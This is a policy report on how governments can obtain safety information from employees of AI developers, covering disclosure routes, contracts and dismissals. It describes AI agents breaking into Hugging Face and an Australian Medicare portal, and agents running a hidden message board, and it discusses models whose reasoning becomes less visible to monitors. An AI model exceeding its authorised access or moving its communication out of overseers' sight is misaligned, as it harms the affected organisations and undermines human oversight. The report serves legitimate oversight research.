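# How governments obtain candid safety information from employees of AI developers

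## What AI company employees know and how governments can learn it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees build, test and use these models before anyone outside does, so they are often the first to learn that a model has a dangerous capability, that a safeguard has failed, or that colleagues disagree about whether to go ahead. Governments usually learn this later, mostly from the companies.

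A disclosure occurs when an employee gives non-public information about a safety concern to someone who can act on it. A receiving authority is a public body that takes in such reports, checks them, and acts on them or refers them elsewhere. Older industries have long experience with both. Nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, aviation authorities collect pilots' reports of their own errors, and securities regulators pay for tips about fraud. It is unclear how much of this experience applies to AI, because only a handful of companies develop it and the facts can change within months.

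*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, counts whistleblower protections among the main ways to fill gaps in what outsiders know about safety practices and testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) warns that details of a company's safeguards could help competitors and attackers, and proposes giving the public summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details through secure channels. The paper discusses disclosures by companies, but the same risk is a reason for employees to take what they know to a government rather than straight to the public.

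### What staff see and outsiders do not

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a frontier model from tests and from the report its developer publishes at release. Neither covers much of what happens before release. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out that model reports describe individual models at the time of public release, and that companies disclose their internal use of AI only when they choose to, with each company using its own metrics. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed the activity mainly to an internal research model that it had never meant to release, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Readers of published model reports would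 have had no reason to know that this model existed.

AI developers now use AI heavily in their own work. Anthropic has reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work for it at any one time in August 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate from company figures that human staff review less than 0.01% of what such agents do. Charnock and colleagues list the facts outsiders would need: how long internal models run without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. An engineer on the right team could supply several of these facts from memory. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but, as Charnock and colleagues note, it does not specify what information about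 internal deployments they should disclose.

Staff also know how a test went, and whether anyone cut it short. Companies admit some of this themselves. Pistillo and colleagues quote one developer's warning that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, or rely on a model for tasks that affect the integrity of an evaluation. Outside assessors do not necessarily learn the rest. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far, readers saw most of the decisive evidence only in redacted form, and a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway. Even a test that nobody has weakened has limits. OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and people who watch a model at work every day see behaviour that no test was set up to find.

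Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but happened not to, are even harder to see from outside. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May 2026 that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand the significance. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but according to Fortune (2026), the company also admitted that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

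Employees can know about a security breach that their company has not disclosed to the public or law enforcement. A hacker once stole details from an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, though he did not reach the systems that house and train its models. Executives told employees at a general meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and saw no threat to national security, according to Mezha.Media's *Хакер викрав секрети OpenAI, але компанія вирішила не розповідати про інцидент публічно* (2024). Some employees feared that China could steal the technology next. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, told management that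 the company was doing too little to keep foreign actors out. He later said he was dismissed for speaking up, which OpenAI denies, as Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reported. The press accounts appeared in July 2024, about fifteen months after the meeting.

### Three kinds of content

What employees have to tell falls into three kinds, and a route that serves one of them well may be useless for another.

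The most familiar kind of information that employees hold is evidence of a broken rule. Suppose a law requires a developer to report the results of its risk assessments, and an engineer has a message showing that the company left out a failed test. The authority receiving the disclosure needs the message, as well as the power to demand other documents and impose a penalty. The engineer needs protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, a lawsuit or other harm resulting from the disclosure. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. The usual legal standard is reasonable belief, so an employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable given the facts they knew.

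Employees can also report incidents, which may not involve a broken rule. When the press revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. OpenAI spoke publicly about the incident only after a Reuters story, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour in training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Incident reports are valuable because others can learn from them, which requires the reports to be prompt and detailed. The person who knows the most detail is often the one who made the mistake, for instance by leaving a network connection open, and the threat of a penalty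 gives that person a strong reason to keep quiet.

Employees can also offer an expert judgement that something legal is dangerous. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected in March 2025 to a company post about its approach to safety. He thought it put the burden of proof on those who urge caution, so that the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems" (Fortune, 2025). No document could prove or refute such a claim, so an official has to test it by questioning the person who makes it and comparing the answers with those of other experts. An office that looks for violations would probably drop the case, a gap that employees of AI companies raised in their 2024 Right to Warn letter.

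One event can yield more than one kind of information. The theft from OpenAI's forum was an incident, and Aschenbrenner's complaint about the company's defences was a judgement. An official who asked only about the theft would have missed the complaint.

### What a candid account requires

Four conditions have to hold before a government gets a candid account from an employee, and the failure of any one can prevent it.

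Employees must be willing to share what they know. If someone says the company fired him for raising a concern, his colleagues may conclude that speaking up is risky, whether or not his account is accurate.

The employee must also be legally free to speak. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing the employer's confidential information. Some employees are also bound by a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the employer, so criticism like Brundage's could breach it even if it revealed nothing confidential.

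Next, the account has to reach someone who understands it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional company in which a few employees expect management to let a new system do AI research on its own and believe this threatens national security. They could warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. The paper's proposed remedies include regular interviews with employees and a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency.

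Finally, someone has to ask the right question. This condition is easy to overlook because people usually picture a whistleblower as someone who already knows that something is wrong. According to the account above, the OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 had no concern to report. Asked generally about safety concerns, the team might have truthfully answered "none", but it might have mentioned the message board if asked what the agents had recently done that nobody could explain.

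### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

An incident in Australia shows how long information can take to reach a government that depends on the company for it. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. When the agent could not get the data it wanted from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system run by Services Australia, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed them from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

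| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
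| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August and puts the gap between breach and notice at 84 days. The small differences probably come from mixing American and Australian dates. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of the delay in notifying his government but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

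As far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody at the company knew of the breach for the first 54 days. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of old records. No hotline or whistleblower law could have shortened that period, because nobody knew there was anything to report. People at OpenAI did know during the next 29 days, when an employee with a safe and obvious place to report could have made a difference. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the meeting did not bring the breach to the government's attention. Whether Altman knew of the breach by then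 is not public. The news then spent nine days inside the Australian government before reaching the Prime Minister's office, after a message about the unprecedented event was sent to an inbox meant for routine tips.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that it was better to inform "even with partial information". The company had no clear duty to do so. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current Australian law. ČT24's *Austrália zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament that they decided for themselves whether to report such cases. On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would make reporting mandatory and set up a new regulator.

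The case also shows a limit on what any employee can tell an authority. OpenAI is using AI to sift 50 petabytes of data in its review of past agent activity, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. No employee could know everything in that much data. As agents do more of the work and people read less of it, an employee may help most by telling an authority which logs exist and where to look in them.

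### Five routes

An employee's knowledge can reach a government by five main routes, which differ first of all in who has to start the process. An employee who has to start it needs courage and must know whom to contact. When the authority starts it, as in an interview or an inspection, the employee only needs to answer honestly, but the authority has to know enough to ask.

The routes also differ in whether the authority receiving a report knows who wrote it. It knows the author of a confidential report and promises not to reveal the name, but it does not know the author of an anonymous one. Officials can go back to a confidential source, check that the person was in a position to know, and ask for missing documents. They can do this with an anonymous source only if the channel lets them reply without learning the person's identity. Anonymity does not depend on anyone keeping a promise,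 but it protects the source less than it seems to when few people knew the information. If the Australian government had received an unsigned tip about the Medicare portal in August 2026, OpenAI could have started its search for the author with the security staff who had documented the breach.

| Route | Who starts it | Is the speaker named? | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A legislature or court, by invitation or legal order; sometimes a witness who volunteers | Usually yes, and in public | Answers on the record, including an expert's judgement of legal but dangerous practices |
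| Protected report | The employee | To the authority if confidential; to nobody if anonymous | Evidence of a broken rule, often with documents |
| Reporting without punishment (a scheme that collects reports of errors for learning and shields the reporter from penalties) | The employee, often the one who made the error | Usually to the scheme only, which removes the name before it shares the report | Accounts of incidents and near misses, and patterns across many of them |
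| Private interview | The authority | To the interviewer, not to the public | Judgements, dissent and facts whose importance the employee had not seen |
| Resident inspection (a government inspector stationed permanently at the site) | The authority | Staff who talk to the inspector are known to the inspector | First-hand observation of tests, internal use and working habits, without waiting for a report |

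## What discourages employees from speaking

All five routes depend on someone at the company being willing to talk, and that person usually has a lot to lose. Some deterrents are in the contracts that employees sign. Others come from employment and immigration law, or from the small number of employers available to people who work on frontier models.

### Contracts and equity

Technology companies routinely ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which tend to define confidential information broadly. An engineer who wants to describe a failed safeguard has to guess whether the company would call any of the description confidential, and a wrong guess can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. Some statutes override non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements when an employee reports to certain authorities, but an employee who has read only the contract may not know that.

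Employees who hold equity can lose more money by breaking such a promise. AI developers pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, or gradually become the employee's property, over several years. If the company can cancel even vested equity, a former employee who speaks out can lose pay for work already done. A privately owned company can do similar harm without cancelling equity. Its shares do not trade on an exchange, so holders can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, and the company may be able to exclude a critic from that sale.

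OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a policy that caused a scandal in May 2024, according to the technology news site The Information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose nearly $2 million and that the agreement would have bound him for life. He said at the time that he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

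The news site Vox obtained the agreements and published them that May, and the company backed down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, according to a news report on CapEdge. The policy became public partly because one person was willing to lose the money. It is unknown how many others signed and kept quiet, because signing meant giving up the right to complain.

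In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments, which NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'* and Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, both set out:

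- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company;
- to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and others;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after internal processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that companies may keep trade secrets and treated going public as a last resort. In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it would keep engaging with governments and civil society.

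A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements, which they called illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. Such a requirement is more serious than a ban on public criticism, because it would let the company learn of a report before the government did.

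Five senators asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. Senator Chuck Grassley later sent his own letter. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may never learn the complaint's outcome unless the agency brings a case.

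### Dismissal, lawsuits and visas

Most OpenAI staff work at will, according to Transformer. Under American law, the company can therefore dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, although some reasons are illegal. An employee who suspects retaliation has to show what the employer's real motive was. A dismissed employee also loses any unvested equity, which at a fast-growing company can be worth far more than the salary.

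It is hard to prove why a company dismissed an employee. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her coworkers could not tell which account was true.

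A company can also sue an employee for revealing trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The details that would make a safety warning convincing, such as a model's design or the results of an unreleased test, may well qualify. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

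Legal threats can discourage people from speaking even without a trial. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, its owner Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. At a later public event in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook, according to Transformer. One AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that supports whistleblowers, for running a campaign that asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, did not name the company.

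Foreign staff may also risk losing their right to stay in the country. In the United States, a skilled worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor the visa, move to a different immigration status or leave. This can discourage employees from speaking even if their employer never threatens them. It is not known how many employees of AI developers keep quiet for this reason.

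### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The fullest account of what preceded the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

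The background is a technical dispute about how much of their reasoning AI models should write out. Current models write out much of it before they answer, and researchers read this text to catch misbehaviour. The three worried about new designs that would leave less of the reasoning in writing. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to commit to avoiding such designs, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal, he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let examine records of the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help read them.

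On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete themselves. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

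OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described (printed in full in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The research leaders denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

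The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint against her unclear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

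Critics see a contradiction in OpenAI's conduct. On 29 September, its president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which developers are to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch, 2026) points out that two days later OpenAI dismissed the employee who was its contact for one such evaluator.

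Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the people who sent the deleted messages cannot use them to clear themselves. The researchers also do not claim to have reported anything to a government, so the case does not show a company punishing employees for doing so. The dismissals may still have discouraged others from speaking. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the letter, in which the three wrote that employees no longer know where they stand. These reports come from people with a grievance, but an unexplained dismissal could plausibly make other employees afraid to speak.

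OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. They were Aschenbrenner, who had warned about foreign spies, and Pavel Izmailov, who also had ties to OpenAI's safety work. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

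Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, responded to the first report of the 2026 dismissals with "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

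Employees also have little reason to risk speaking up if they expect it to do no good. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote in the House letter that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

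California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general accused the company of having an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the allegation.

### Monitoring and the loss of influence

A search for a leak can extend to inspecting employees' personal phones. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and a real whistleblower would have good reason to use them. Yet he and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited those messages as a reason for dismissal. An employee may therefore look guilty for hiding a conversation, even if leaving it readable could reveal a source.

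Work systems also keep records that could identify an employee who gathered test results shortly before a regulator received a tip. In an unrelated criminal case against an OpenAI engineer, prosecutors described what he had looked up with an AI tool that the company provides to its staff. Even asking about the rules may attract notice. According to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*, at least one former insider said that managers would automatically hear if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing.

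Some employees keep quiet because they do not want to lose their influence. A researcher on good terms with management can take a proposal to the board, as Balesni did. Employees who resign or are dismissed lose that access, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Managers can also reduce an employee's influence without dismissing them, for example by leaving them out of meetings. One respondent to an anonymous AIWI survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal, human resources formally warned him for sharing a security memo with OpenAI's board.

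Safety researchers at different companies often know one another, so if one developer accuses an employee of leaking, others may hesitate to hire that person. When employees who worry about safety leave, those who stay also have fewer colleagues who might back up a warning. Transformer reported that by May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left OpenAI, and that the company had shut down the team that worked on controlling future, more powerful systems.

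### What company reporting channels promise

Companies offer internal reporting channels as an alternative, which let an employee take a concern past their manager, for example to a hotline, a compliance officer or a committee of the board. These channels keep secrets inside the company, and the people who investigate may understand the technology, but those investigators work for the organisation under suspicion.

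In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers about their policies. The table gives some of their answers, which are self-reported.

| Provision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers credible safety concerns that may break no rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only violations of law |
| Explicitly covers misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators or the public | No | Yes | Yes | No |
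| Accepts anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but specifies no technical protection |
| Protects disclosures outside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to a competent regulator |
| Specifies remedies for employees who suffer retaliation, such as reinstatement or compensation | No | No | No | No |

All four companies said they protect employees who report in good faith or with reasonable cause. OpenAI also said it uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Anthropic said its agreements contain no clauses that could deter disclosures about safety.

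OpenAI said that it sets no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report, and that it specifically protects disclosures to agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". A government institute that tests models but enforces no law might fall outside that wording, and a nonprofit such as METR almost certainly would. The lack of remedies also matters, because a ban on retaliation helps employees little if the company has not committed to repairing the damage.

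OpenAI was the first major developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found the 2024 version general, with few specific guarantees, and noted that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI updated the policy in 2026, after similar steps by Anthropic, according to The Information. AIWI rated six developers on openness and counted only OpenAI's policy as public, though its table may not reflect Anthropic's latest steps. None of the six published outcomes, such as how many reports it received or how many of the people who made them later left. Without such figures, employees have to trust that the company will keep its promises.

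AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a large share did not know about their company's system for reporting concerns or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. The interviews show that these fears exist but not how common they are, because AIWI campaigns on this subject and does not say how many people it interviewed.

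Internal channels still matter to governments because employees tend to try them first. AIWI cites SEC figures from 2021 showing that about three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised their concern inside the company. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which more reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This may be partly because better-run companies have better channels. If a channel fails, an authority may hear of a problem only after the employee has lost months or become known inside the company as the person who complained.

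### How many employees hold back

There is little good data on what discourages employees from speaking. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey of staff at six developers: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. They ask what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public yet. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI checks that they are genuine partly through questions that only an insider could easily answer. This protects respondents but makes the sample hard to verify. The survey will also miss employees who are too frightened to take part.

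Anonymous signatures on an open letter give a rough measure of employees' reluctance to speak publicly. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. A copy of the list from 28 July, posted online (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, with the largest groups from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). Of all the signatories, 267 (23.5%) did not give their names.

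This letter was fairly safe to sign because it revealed no secrets and its named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many people still withheld their names, which suggests that caution is widespread, although some may have feared publicity or online abuse more than their employer. The count also leaves out everyone who agreed with the letter but did not sign. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which concerned their employer's own conduct, did so anonymously. Four people are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the difference is consistent with employees being more cautious when the subject is their own employer.

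### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have strong reasons to prevent leaks. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, has in effect stolen the model. Methods are even harder to guard, because an employee can pass on an important idea in a short conversation that no technical barrier will stop. Contracts and the threat of dismissal are among the few remaining defences.

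Some of the pressure for tighter security has come from staff. OpenAI employees began warning management and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. The company kept most of its code in one large store, where people with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their work, and some employees feared that a foreign government could obtain those details. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reports that AI agents have made the problem worse because they can search large volumes of documents quickly. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain its models' weights.

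AI developers face a real threat from insiders. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on a charge of hiding a recording device in a meeting room used by executives. According to court filings, he had also searched for internal documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. Investigators found that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. A court has not yet ruled on the charge.

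Leaks can also harm safety directly. When The Information wrote about Astra's design, Pachocki called the report confused but worried that it could start a race among developers to build models that nobody can monitor. Balesni, Korbak and Wang also feared such models. A company may therefore have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to investigate a leak like this.

These dangers justify limiting who receives sensitive information, but they are a weaker reason to withhold it from a public authority that can keep it secure. Developers already share some of it with outsiders on terms they choose. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It also told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

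OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may publish what it learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang had already warned that employees might be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on.

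## Testimony and compelled answers

Legislatures and some agencies can ask employees for an account without waiting for them to come forward, and many can order one if an employee declines. An order also helps the employee, because an employer has a weaker case against someone who could not lawfully refuse.

### From invitation to deposition

In the US Congress, an inquiry usually starts with a letter or phone call from committee staff asking someone to talk in private. Staff use the conversation to learn what that person saw first-hand, which documents exist and who else was present. These interviews are normally voluntary and unsworn, although knowingly lying in one is a federal crime. The committee may then hold a closed briefing, where members can hear details that would help a competitor or an attacker if made public. It may also invite the person to a public hearing, where witnesses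 usually submit a written statement beforehand and often take an oath.

If a person or company refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. The most thorough questioning happens in a deposition, where committee lawyers question one witness under oath, for hours if they need to, and a reporter transcribes every word. At a hearing, each senator typically has five to seven minutes, and a practised witness can use up much of that with a general answer. The Justice Department can prosecute anyone who defies a subpoena for contempt, but it decides whether to do so. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order compliance. Either course can take months.

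A subpoena issued to someone who is willing to testify, which lawyers call a friendly subpoena, allows the witness to tell a former employer that the law required the testimony. A non-disclosure agreement does not normally excuse anyone from answering a valid subpoena. Someone who testifies by invitation has less protection, although some statutes protect voluntary witnesses too.

A witness under subpoena can still withhold some information. In the United States, individuals may refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, though companies may not. Courts and agencies also respect attorney-client privilege, which protects a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Congress maintains that this privilege does not bind it, but committees often negotiate over privilege claims. Companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating an incident, so they may claim privilege over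 the best internal account of what happened.

Lawyers who represent the company can prepare employees for questioning and sit beside them during it. This is legal and often sensible, since nervous witnesses make mistakes. But these lawyers owe their loyalty to the company, so an employee who wants to contradict management needs a separate lawyer.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on what insiders think of AI companies. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records that all four witnesses took an oath. Only William Saunders had been an OpenAI employee. He worked there as a researcher for three years and resigned in February 2024. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta.

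Saunders's most specific claim, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Stealing a model would be far more serious than the hacker's theft from the staff forum. Saunders also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing.

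Toner said that many people inside the companies take seriously the goal of building AI as capable as a human. By her account, many think they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some think it could take as little as one to three. Many also believe that success could, at worst, lead to human extinction. People outside the companies tended to dismiss such talk as science fiction or marketing.

The security claim could be checked, because OpenAI's records should show who had access to what and when engineers fixed the weaknesses. But Saunders gave no dates and did not describe the flaws, and the appendix to his statement was the Right to Warn letter. To learn more, the senators would have needed the company's records or its security staff. If they asked for either, the request does not appear to be public. Toner's account of colleagues' beliefs is harder to document, but a committee could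 test it by asking more people the same questions.

Saunders told the senators that if they wanted insiders to report problems, they had to provide "a clear point of contact, and legal protections". Two years later, the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Congress had done little to follow up even on its own bipartisan working group's recommendations on AI. The subcommittee's two senior members, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, its leading Republican, stayed interested. Both wrote to OpenAI in September 2026 with questions about its agents, although the Hugging Face attack would probably have prompted those letters anyway.

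### What Frances Haugen's documents added

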